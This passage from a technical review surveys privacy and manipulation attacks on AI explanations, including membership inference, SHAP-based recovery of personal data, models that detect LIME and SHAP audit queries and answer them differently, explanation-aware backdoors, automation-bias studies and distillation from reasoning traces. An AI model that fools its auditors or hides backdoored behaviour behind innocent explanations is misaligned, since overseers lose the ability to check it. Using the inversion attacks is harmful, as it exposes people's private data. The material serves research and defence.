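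### The distance to the counterfactual

If training pushes the boundary away from the training records, those records should also be further from their counterfactuals. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, used this distance in an attack that needs only one counterfactual for each person. (Recourse is the advice a counterfactual gives about how to reverse a decision.) Like the attack that uses the spread of the scores, this one doesn't require the attacker to know the correct answer.

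Using one distance threshold for everybody is crude, because some people are far from the boundary whether or not the model was trained on their data. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also tried a version that adjusts for each person. The attacker trains shadow models on data that excludes the person and records the distance from the person to each model's counterfactual. Suppose the real service gives an applicant a counterfactual at a distance of 6. If the shadow models' distances fall between 2 and 4, the applicant was probably in the training data. But a distance of 6 doesn't help the attacker tell if the shadow models' distances range from 3 to 9.

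The attack worked best on HELOC, a dataset about people with home equity lines of credit, when the counterfactuals came from CCHVAE, a method that uses a generative model to propose realistic ones. The attack's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.679, meaning it had a 67.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing would score 0.5.

AUC averages over everyone, but an attacker may care only about the cases where they can be confident. The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attacker who wants few mistakes can set a strict threshold that keeps the false-positive rate low, for example at 1%. At that rate, the attack identified 5.13% of members on HELOC.

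At those rates, an attacker who tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would correctly flag 513 members and wrongly flag 100 non-members. The attacker would miss about 95% of the members, but roughly 84% of the people flagged would have been in the data. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would flag 100 people from each group, so only half of those flagged would be members.

Outside a test, the attacker may face a much less even mix of members and non-members. With 10,000 members and a million non-members, the same attack would flag 513 members and 10,000 non-members, so only about 5% of the records it flagged would be members. Some researchers therefore also report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

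When a random search around the applicant's record generated the HELOC counterfactuals instead, the version of the attack that adjusts for the person had an AUC of 0.503, barely above guessing. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it still found 3.72% of training-set members, almost four times as many as guessing would.

Most of the other results were close to chance. On the Adult income data and a dataset of diabetic patients, AUC ranged from 0.497 to 0.510 across the methods tested, and the attacks found between 0.8% and 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A service that returns counterfactuals may therefore reveal almost nothing about who was in its training data.

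The HELOC result with CCHVAE also contradicts the theory behind the attack, because members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the rule to make the attack work. They suggest that the generative model tends to produce examples that resemble its own training records, and that this effect outweighed the movement of the boundary. If so, the tool that generates the counterfactuals leaks data as well as the classifier, and an attacker needs to know which tool the service uses.

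The attack was much stronger on artificial data with many features. Against logistic regression, it outperformed attacks that used the loss and the correct answers, so the explanation contained information that the loss did not. Enlarging a neural network made little difference when there were 50 features but greatly improved the attack when there were 150. The real datasets all had fewer than 50 features, which may be one reason the results on them were weak.

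*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) makes the other attack more precise in the same way. Its versions apply a likelihood-ratio test to the spread and overall size of a record's attributions, instead of setting one threshold for all records.

Ezzeddine and colleagues compared membership inference with and without counterfactuals on EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), in a preprint described by Oksuz and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 58% without counterfactuals to 77% with them. That is a large increase in leakage, but it comes from one dataset, and the figures are not comparable with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who used a different test procedure.

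### How confidence falls when an image changes

In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker ranks an image's pixels by importance, alters the most or least important regions by increasing amounts, and records how the model's confidence falls. The pattern of decline tends to differ between training images and new ones, and a second model learns to tell them apart.

On CIFAR-100, this attack had an AUC between 0.915 and 0.931, depending on which of seven explanation methods it used. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it would correctly identify 220 to 370 members and mistake 10 non-members for members.

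These results are strong, but the explanations don't account for all of the gain. The version without explanations, which only disturbed segments of each image, showed that part of it came from querying the model repeatedly with altered images. An attacker can do that even if a service gives no explanations. The seven explanation methods work in quite different ways but gave nearly the same AUC, which may also mean that the choice of explanation mattered less than the rest of the procedure.

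A related attack works on services that return only a label. The attacker derives feature importance themselves and uses it to choose altered versions of a record, with at most 500 queries. The attack reaches high precision by concentrating on records that are especially easy to identify. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of risk to the average person in the training data, though the attack may matter a great deal to the people it selects.

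### Explanations that show training records

Some explanations directly reveal that certain records were in the training data, because they show the training records that most influenced a decision. An attacker can submit a record and check whether the service returns that same record to explain the result. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data.

In an appendix, Shokri and colleagues tested this on models trained on about 2,000 records each. When the service returned the five most influential records, 21% of the Adult records and 63% of the Hospital records appeared in their own explanations. Unusual people were often more exposed. When the service returned only the most influential record, it revealed the records of 61% of children under ten in the Hospital data, compared with 33% of all patients. The 61% is a rough figure because each training set included only about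 four such children, or 0.2% of the data. But people under 20 in the Adult data were less exposed than average.

An attacker can also try to recover records they have never seen. Shokri and colleagues designed each query so that the records already found would have no influence, which forces the service to return a different one. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training examples in a set of dog and fish photographs, each converted to 2,048 numbers. It recovered under 5% of the Adult and Hospital data, which have far fewer features, although using the revealed records as new queries recovered significantly more.

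Publishing a global surrogate can also expose training records. Naretto and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, found that a surrogate could reveal more about which records were in the training data than the model it was meant to explain. An organisation that publishes a surrogate for outside scrutiny should therefore test it for such leaks separately from the original model.

### Leakage across 15 explanation methods

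These studies used different attacks and data, so they can't show which kinds of explanation leak most. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 explanation methods using the same attack on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). The attack used only the explanations, without labels or confidence scores. For six of the methods, the table gives the share of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would find 0.1% of them.

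| Method | How it explains an image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Finds a small set of regions that is enough to keep the prediction the same | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| Deconvolution | Computes a modified gradient | 16.1% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| Saliency map | Shows the size of the gradient at each pixel | 5.2% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| SHAP | Scores regions by their average contribution | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
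| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one | 4.9% | 16.4% | 43.5% |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time and measures the change | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the leakage mainly to an explanation's sparsity, extreme gradient values, and sensitivity. An explanation is sparse when a few features account for most of it and the rest score close to zero. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They reached this conclusion by comparing families of methods and varying each method's settings. SHAP, for example, leaked less when it scored fewer, larger regions. They don't give a figure for how much each property contributes on its own.

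These properties seem more useful for predicting leakage than the type of method. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe gradient methods as the most vulnerable, but Anchors uses no gradients and leaked most on two of the three datasets. It does produce sparse explanations, because it keeps only the regions needed to hold the prediction steady. Occlusion also alters the image but leaked very little. Leakage also depended on the data, ranging from 4.9% to 43.5% for Integrated Gradients.

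Shokri and colleagues had found no leakage from SmoothGrad or LIME in earlier tests, but the newer attack identified about 10% of members on CIFAR-10 with each method. This doesn't settle whether the methods are dangerous in practice, because the attacker already had 10,000 images from the target's training set and used them to train its shadow model. Ben Hmida and colleagues also ran each attack 20 times with different random starting points and reported the best run.

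The attack was also trained on members and non-members drawn from different distributions, so it may have learned partly to tell two kinds of image apart rather than to recognise training records. When the shadow model's members and non-members came from the same distribution, the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10, depending on the method, or from chance to about five times chance. Removing the list of true members weakened the attack less. With a shadow model trained on entirely separate images, it still found between 0.9% and 9% of members across the seven methods tested.

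It is also unclear how much leakage depends on overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than new data. Shokri and colleagues found that their attacks grew stronger as the model trained for longer and overfitted more. Ben Hmida and colleagues raised a CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%, but the attack's success rate changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point for six of the seven explanation methods tested. For the seventh, Grad-CAM++, it fell from 18% to 6%. Developers who reduce overfitting should probably not assume that this makes their explanations safe.

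### Working back to the explained person's record

Attacks on training data are mostly uncertain, and several gain little from the explanation. An explanation can reveal much more about the person it concerns, because it depends directly on that person's data. The attacker needs to obtain the person's report for this kind of model inversion.

The calculation that revealed the loan applicant's income works for SHAP with any linear model whose features are independent. In such a model, adding a patient's age always changes the expected score by the same amount, whichever other features SHAP has already added: the weight for age multiplied by the gap between the patient's age and the average age. The attribution is the average of these identical changes, and anyone can rearrange the formula to get the value:

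$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x_i = \frac{\phi_i}{w_i} + \mu_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution for feature $i$, $w_i$ its weight, $x_i$ the person's value and $\mu_i$ the average value. Suppose the weight is 0.03 per year of age, the average patient is 50, and a patient's report gives age an attribution of 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.03 gives 20 years above the average, so the patient is 70.

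The attacker can work out the weight and the average with two queries. They send the service two made-up patients, aged 40 and 60, and receive attributions of −0.3 and 0.3. The attribution rises by 0.6 over 20 years, so the weight is 0.03 per year. It crosses zero halfway between the two ages, so the average age is 50. If the two patients differ in every feature, the same queries reveal the weight and average for every feature. The attacker can then decode any number of other people's reports without sending another query.

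A feature with a weight of zero always has an attribution of zero, so its value stays hidden. Rounding also makes the recovered value less exact. If the report gives attributions to one decimal place, 0.6 could mean anything from 0.55 to 0.65, and the patient's age could be anywhere from about 68 to 72. With a weight ten times smaller, the same rounding would leave a range more than 30 years wide.

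Oksuz and colleagues reviewed two studies of attacks that recover personal data from explanations. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, let an attacker reconstruct the input to a linear regression without error. They also tested other models on census, bank-marketing and credit-card data, where the attack's success depended on the model and on the optimisation method used to search for the input.

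Luo and colleagues tested explanations from the cloud services of Google and Microsoft and from an IBM toolkit. The attacker could not apply the formula directly, because commercial tools usually return approximate Shapley values and the models were not linear. Instead, the attacker had to learn from their own queries how feature values relate to attributions. The attack worked to varying degrees on neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, with neural networks generally the most vulnerable.

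Luo and colleagues recovered the more important features more reliably, which is consistent with how rounding works, since an error in the attribution matters less when the weight is large. The features that matter most to a medical or credit model may well be the ones a person would most like to keep private. Luo and colleagues also considered attackers with no data resembling the victims', so lacking such data doesn't necessarily rule out the attack.

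### Images

A saliency map has the same layout as the image it explains, so a map that highlights the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face also shows where they are. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct images from a model's predictions and saliency maps. Its reconstructions were better than those made from predictions alone, and they improved further when the network preserved each map's layout instead of flattening it into a list of numbers.

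Some services return a separate map for each possible class, showing which parts of the image count towards that class. Oksuz and colleagues reported that these sets of maps increased the risk, because each map can reveal a different part of the image. Zhao and colleagues also generated substitute explanations for a model that gave none, and this improved reconstructions.

It is hard to judge how serious a reconstruction is from its overall similarity to the original image. A blurred face may still be recognisable, and a reconstruction may score well mainly because its background matches. Oksuz and colleagues recommend also testing whether the reconstructed image lets someone identify the person or infer a sensitive attribute.

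### Attributes the model never received

An attacker may want only one fact about a person, such as their race or sex. Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to infer these attributes from explanations. They tested models that received the sensitive attribute as an input and models that never received it, even during training. In both cases, across four datasets and four types of model, the explanations revealed more than the predictions did. Giving the classifier the predictions as well as the explanations did not consistently improve the attack and sometimes weakened it.

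Explanations can reveal an attribute the model never received because other features are correlated with it. Suppose a lender removes sex from its data but keeps occupation and working hours, which differ on average between men and women. The attribution scores for those features will then differ on average too. An attacker who has explanations for some applicants whose sex they know can train a classifier on those explanations and use it to infer other applicants' sex from theirs. A label of "approved" or "refused" carries far less of this information than a score for each feature.

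Organisations sometimes remove sensitive attributes from their data to make discrimination less likely or to protect privacy. Duddu and Boutet's results suggest that an attacker can still infer those attributes from the explanations. How much the attacker gains depends on how well they could have guessed without the explanations, for instance by always naming the largest group.

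## Operators and auditors misled by explanations

Explanations can also harm the people they are meant to help, such as the analyst at the substation, a doctor or an auditor. Sometimes an adversary has tampered with the explanation so that it misrepresents how the model reached its output. In other cases, nobody has tampered with the explanation, but it makes a wrong output more convincing. Better security can reduce tampering, but it doesn't prevent the second problem, which involves no adversary.

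### Models that recognise an audit

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by querying the model on invented records. To explain why the lender refused someone, LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many invented applicants, and SHAP mixes the applicant's own values with values from other applicants. Many of these records look unrealistic, such as one for a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

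In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer can exploit this. The developer trains a detector to tell real records from artificial ones, using LIME or SHAP to produce as many artificial examples as they need. The deployed model then applies a different rule to each kind of record:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial} \end{cases}$$

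Suppose $f$ refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, while $h$ uses a harmless criterion, such as whether the applicant has a landline. An auditor uses LIME to explain a refusal, and LIME sends the model 1,000 artificial applicants. If the detector flags 950 of them as artificial, $h$ decides those cases. LIME fits its simple model mostly to those decisions and ranks the landline as the most important factor, although $f$ refused the real applicant because of their neighbourhood. Volkswagen cheated diesel emissions tests in a similar way, with software that reduced emissions when it detected test conditions.

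Slack and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, German credit applications and data about crime in US communities. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) adapted it to intrusion detection, where a false explanation could help pass off an intrusion as ordinary traffic. Arreche and Abdallah tested three methods, including Integrated Gradients, that compute explanations from a neural network's internals, and reported high robustness scores for them. But an outside auditor who can only send queries can't use such methods.

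The auditor can also collect real decisions and compare refusal rates between neighbourhoods. The detector can't protect the lender from this comparison, because the lender gains from the discriminatory rule only if the detector sends genuine records to $f$. The comparison doesn't show why any one person was refused.

### Backdoors with innocent explanations

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign might make a model classify the sign as a speed limit sign. An ordinary backdoor can leave a clue, because a saliency map of the misclassified sign may highlight the sticker. Some defences search for this clue automatically.

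Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, another dissertation from Karlsruhe, presents explanation-aware backdoors that hide it. The attacker trains the model to produce a chosen explanation as well as a chosen label. In simplified form, the training process minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, d\big(e(x),\, r\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ measures the error in the label, $d$ is the distance between the model's explanation $e(x)$ and the explanation $r$ that the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. For ordinary signs, the attacker uses the correct labels and normal explanations. For signs with the sticker, they use the wrong label and a map that highlights an area such as the middle of the sign. The attacker can achieve both aims because a network's predictions at particular inputs don't determine how steeply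 its output changes around those inputs. They can therefore alter the gradients, and the maps that depend on them, while leaving most predictions unchanged.

Noppel distinguishes attacks that change only the explanation, only the prediction, or both. If only the explanation changes, a discriminatory decision can appear to have a respectable reason. If only the prediction changes, a misread traffic sign keeps the explanation map of a normal one. Noppel tested the third kind on Drebin, which detects Android malware. An analyst could then see a malicious app labelled harmless, with harmless-looking features given as the reasons.

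Changing a model's training objective requires control over the model, which a supplier or an insider might have. Noppel's composite attacks require less control, because the attacker only poisons the training data to plant an ordinary backdoor, then makes small changes to each triggered input to forge its explanation. An operator who trains the model in-house could still be exposed if some of the data comes from elsewhere.

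Noppel extends adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to withstand them. The extended version is also meant to keep the explanations correct. It addresses inputs manipulated after the model is in use, a different problem from a backdoor trained into the model by a supplier.

### Changing the explanation of one image

An adversary who can't influence training may still be able to alter an image before the model receives it. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that small changes to an image could disrupt the explanation of the model's prediction without changing the predicted class. Such attacks usually required access to the model's weights, but *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents one that requires only the predictions and explanations the system returns.

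Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog" and ranks "cat" second. The attacker searches a collection of images for the one that the model most confidently labels "cat", and obtains its explanation. They select the colour values that the explanation scores highest, then blend them into the dog photograph at the same positions:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}$$

Here $x$ is a colour value in the dog photograph, $\bar{x}$ is the value at the same position in the cat image, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. With $\alpha = 0.06$, a value of 200 in the dog photograph becomes 194 if the corresponding value in the cat image is 100. All the other values stay the same.

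Pesce and colleagues tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, with two networks and three explanation methods. The attack changed the explanations much more than random noise of the same strength did, but it changed the networks' confidence in their predictions little. The effect was larger on the vision transformer, the newer design.

It is less clear whether the change would mislead anyone. Pesce and colleagues added up the differences between the two explanations at every pixel, but saliency maps are grainy, so two maps can differ at most pixels and still highlight the same part of the dog. The strongest settings also made the alteration quite visible. Pesce and colleagues warn that a manipulated medical image could keep the correct diagnosis but suggest a false cause, which might lead a clinician to prescribe the wrong treatment. Their experiments used everyday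 photographs and did not test this.

### Audits that rely on explanations

Auditors need to consider who could have altered an explanation. In the attack by Slack and colleagues, the developer does this. The developer is also the party under audit and may know which explanation tool the auditor will use. If the model contains a backdoor, the developer may be a victim too. The auditor could get accurate explanations for thousands of ordinary inputs because none contains the trigger. If someone has altered an image, the model may be sound and only the explanation for that image misleading.

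A reassuring explanation is therefore weaker evidence than an incriminating one. A lender is unlikely to fake a result in which LIME shows its model relying heavily on neighbourhood. If LIME shows that neighbourhood doesn't matter, the lender may be honest, or may have built the model to recognise LIME's queries and answer them differently. Auditors can still use explanations to decide what to investigate, but they need other evidence, such as the model's decisions on real cases, before they clear it.

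Auditors also need to know that the audited model is the one in use, because a lender that can swap models after the audit doesn't need a detector.

### Following wrong advice that has no explanation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It can be strong even when the system gives no reasons, so knowing how often people accept wrong outputs without an explanation helps in judging whether an honest explanation makes those outputs more convincing.

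In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

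These figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical studies, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. That may have made the radiologists check less carefully. The study does show that many of them would follow a wrong suggestion even with no argument for it.

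*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings of brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Only nine readers took part across all groups, but experience protected them more than it did readers in the mammography study.

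In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their diagnoses worsened to a similar extent in both cases. So when someone accepts a wrong output that came with an explanation, the explanation may have contributed little to that decision.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied how much people trust wrong answers when a language model's explanation supports them. They describe this as an attack in which the adversary can't change the answer but controls how the explanation presents it, for example by rewriting the text before it reaches the user. The user would face much the same problem without an adversary, because language models often produce fluent explanations for their mistakes.

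Fan and colleagues had a language model write explanations for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset. The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether it came from the explanation, their own knowledge, their trust in AI or something else.

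To compare the ratings, Fan and colleagues defined the trust miscalibration gap, which is average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in right ones:

$$\Delta T = \bar{T}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{T}_{\text{right}}$$

People who can tell right answers from wrong ones should have a large negative gap. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

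| Ratings included | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
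| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

Participants said they relied on the explanation for about 65% of their ratings, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. This may be partly because a hard exam question often has a wrong option that looks more natural than the right one.

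The gap of −0.06 in trust was not statistically significant ($p = 0.253$), but trust may still have differed slightly. The $p$-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to +0.04, so a gap of half a point would be very hard to reconcile with these ratings. This calculation treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave 40.

A bigger problem is that right and wrong answers scored nearly the same only among the ratings that people attributed to the explanation. Across all ratings, right answers scored 0.37 points higher. Participants gave a reason with their rating, and someone who spotted a mistake could well have credited their own knowledge, which would put that rating outside the explanation group. The group would then contain mostly cases where nobody had noticed anything wrong, and the two averages would be close however persuasive the explanations were.

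The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so the trust miscalibration gap can't be used to tell whether the explanations affected trust. If people would have given the same wrong answers a trust rating of 4.5 without explanations, then the explanations had no effect, and the gap reflects only how hard the questions were. If they would have given 3.5, the explanations added a full point.

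Trust ratings also don't directly measure decisions. An average of 4.5 is only half a point above the middle of the scale, and the participants didn't have to risk money or a patient's health on the answer. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, whereas people usually work with tools that are right most of the time. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, so some participants may have become suspicious. Fan and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, but professionals with expertise and responsibility for the outcome could do better than these participants.

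Fan and colleagues also compared styles of explanation and concluded that wrong answers were most persuasive when the explanation resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language were less persuasive. This is plausible, but their ranking of individual styles is fragile. They combined seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats, which makes 126 styles. If the ratings were spread evenly, each style would have about 49 for wrong answers and 16 for right answers. With so few ratings, some styles would look much more persuasive than average by chance.

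Fan and colleagues' claim that people with high initial trust in AI are especially vulnerable is also doubtful. They base it on these participants' relatively high average rating for wrong answers, 4.61. But the same participants rated right answers 5.78, a gap of −1.17. They therefore distinguished between the two much better than participants did overall, and may simply give higher ratings in general.

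### Clinical trials of explanations

Researchers often propose explanations as a remedy for automation bias. After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reasons, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI bias may impair accuracy*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Their study included the control group that Fan and colleagues' study lacked.

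Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine case descriptions and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with an AI prediction. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone, according to the medical news service MDedge. The explanations were heat maps over the patient's chest X-ray. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

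Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. The trial gives no good evidence that clinicians can rely on heat maps to protect them from a biased model. It also doesn't support the claim that explanations make a wrong output more convincing, since accuracy was a little higher with them than without.

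The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features that could have warned clinicians of the bias, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a heat map shows which part of an image affected the output, not which property of that part. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs has to guess that the model is responding to bone density, then realise that bone density is standing in for age, which they may not do while diagnosing a patient.

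A study of pregnancy scans also found that explanations changed little on average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated gestational age on their own, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The predictions improved their estimates, but adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their reported trust in it. Their confidence rose at each stage, though practice may have contributed, since they were doing the task for the third time by the last stage.

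That average combines different individual reactions. Among clinicians who found the explanations helpful, some estimates became more confident and others less, which suggests they used the explanations to decide when to be sure. The other clinicians' estimates mostly stayed in the middle of the scale. An average can therefore hide a benefit to some clinicians, and could also hide harm to others.

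*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool that underlines behaviours relevant to autism in a child's records, matches them to diagnostic criteria and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was correct, trainees using the tool were right in 68.75% of decisions and fully trained clinicians in 56.25%. When it was wrong, trainees were right in none of their decisions and fully trained clinicians in 66.67%.

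The zero is less striking than it looks because trainees made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion. That is the only number that fits both the published percentages and the totals, which were 24 correct decisions out of 42 with the tool. Leroy and colleagues also compared the whole tool with no tool, so even a larger study of this design couldn't show whether the underlined evidence misled the trainees or whether they would have accepted the suggestions without it.

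The same uncertainty affects trials of language models, which usually give advice and argument together. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult a language model about six cases. In one group, researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for half of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not prevent the harm. The course may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

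### Explanations that people can check

There is also evidence that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that features such as heat maps, similar past cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-two, including some of the 38, found that the format mattered, because some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

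An explanation can make people more accurate and still lead them to rely too much on a model. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model 90%. An explanation that persuades the doctor to follow the model every time would raise the doctor's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the doctor would also accept every mistake the model makes, including ones they would have caught alone. This would look like a success in a study that reports only overall accuracy. Reliance has improved in a stronger sense if people accept more of the model's correct outputs without accepting more of its errors.

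Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when checking the explanation is much easier than solving the task. A path drawn through a maze, for example, is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much people could earn. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking.

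Many explanations of AI decisions are hard to check. A refused loan applicant can't tell from an attribution of −20 for income whether the lender's model treats income sensibly. Sánchez hypothesizes that differences in how easily people can check AI output could explain why AI has helped clinicians more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis. In one trial with 685 patients, a system that marked possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can inspect a marked spot immediately, whereas checking a written argument for a diagnosis may take about as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. The trial did not test Sánchez's hypothesis, because it did not compare marks with other kinds of output.

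Even a mark that is easy to check can draw attention away from everything else. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviewed, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The substation display could have the same effect if it ranks the features behind an alarm and the analyst stops examining the lowest-ranked ones.

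The order in which people receive information may also matter. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) argues that an explanation encourages people to look for evidence that fits the model's account, particularly when they are short of time. It cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to form their own judgement first. Fan and colleagues mention another approach, from Khan and colleagues, in which two language models argue for different answers, whereas a single explanation gives only the case for the answer the model chose. People who read such debates could identify errors even on questions beyond their own expertise.

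## Publishing a language model's reasoning, weights and training data

Most leading language models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Readers can use it to check an answer, but competitors can train their own models on it. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. It resembles the extraction of classifiers, except that a distiller usually wants the teacher's abilities and doesn't need identical outputs.

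### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In the usual form of distillation, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable, by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens the teacher wrote, and $p$ is the probability the student gives to each token, based on the question and the tokens before it.

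Suppose the question is 17 × 24. If the teacher returns only "408", the student has to learn to produce it in a single step. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may memorise the answer, which won't help it with 18 × 23. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that these add up to 408, the student can learn three easy steps that work for other multiplications.

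In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference traces make, using DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its traces. The traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on R1's outputs for 10,000 questions. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, Qwen scored 28.3% before fine-tuning, 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone, and 43.7% after training on both traces and answers.

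*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer give customers readable traces. Their services show a summary or hide the reasoning entirely. The companies do this partly to make distillation harder and partly because a trace can reveal a service's confidential instructions and safety rules, or contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

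### Reports of large-scale copying

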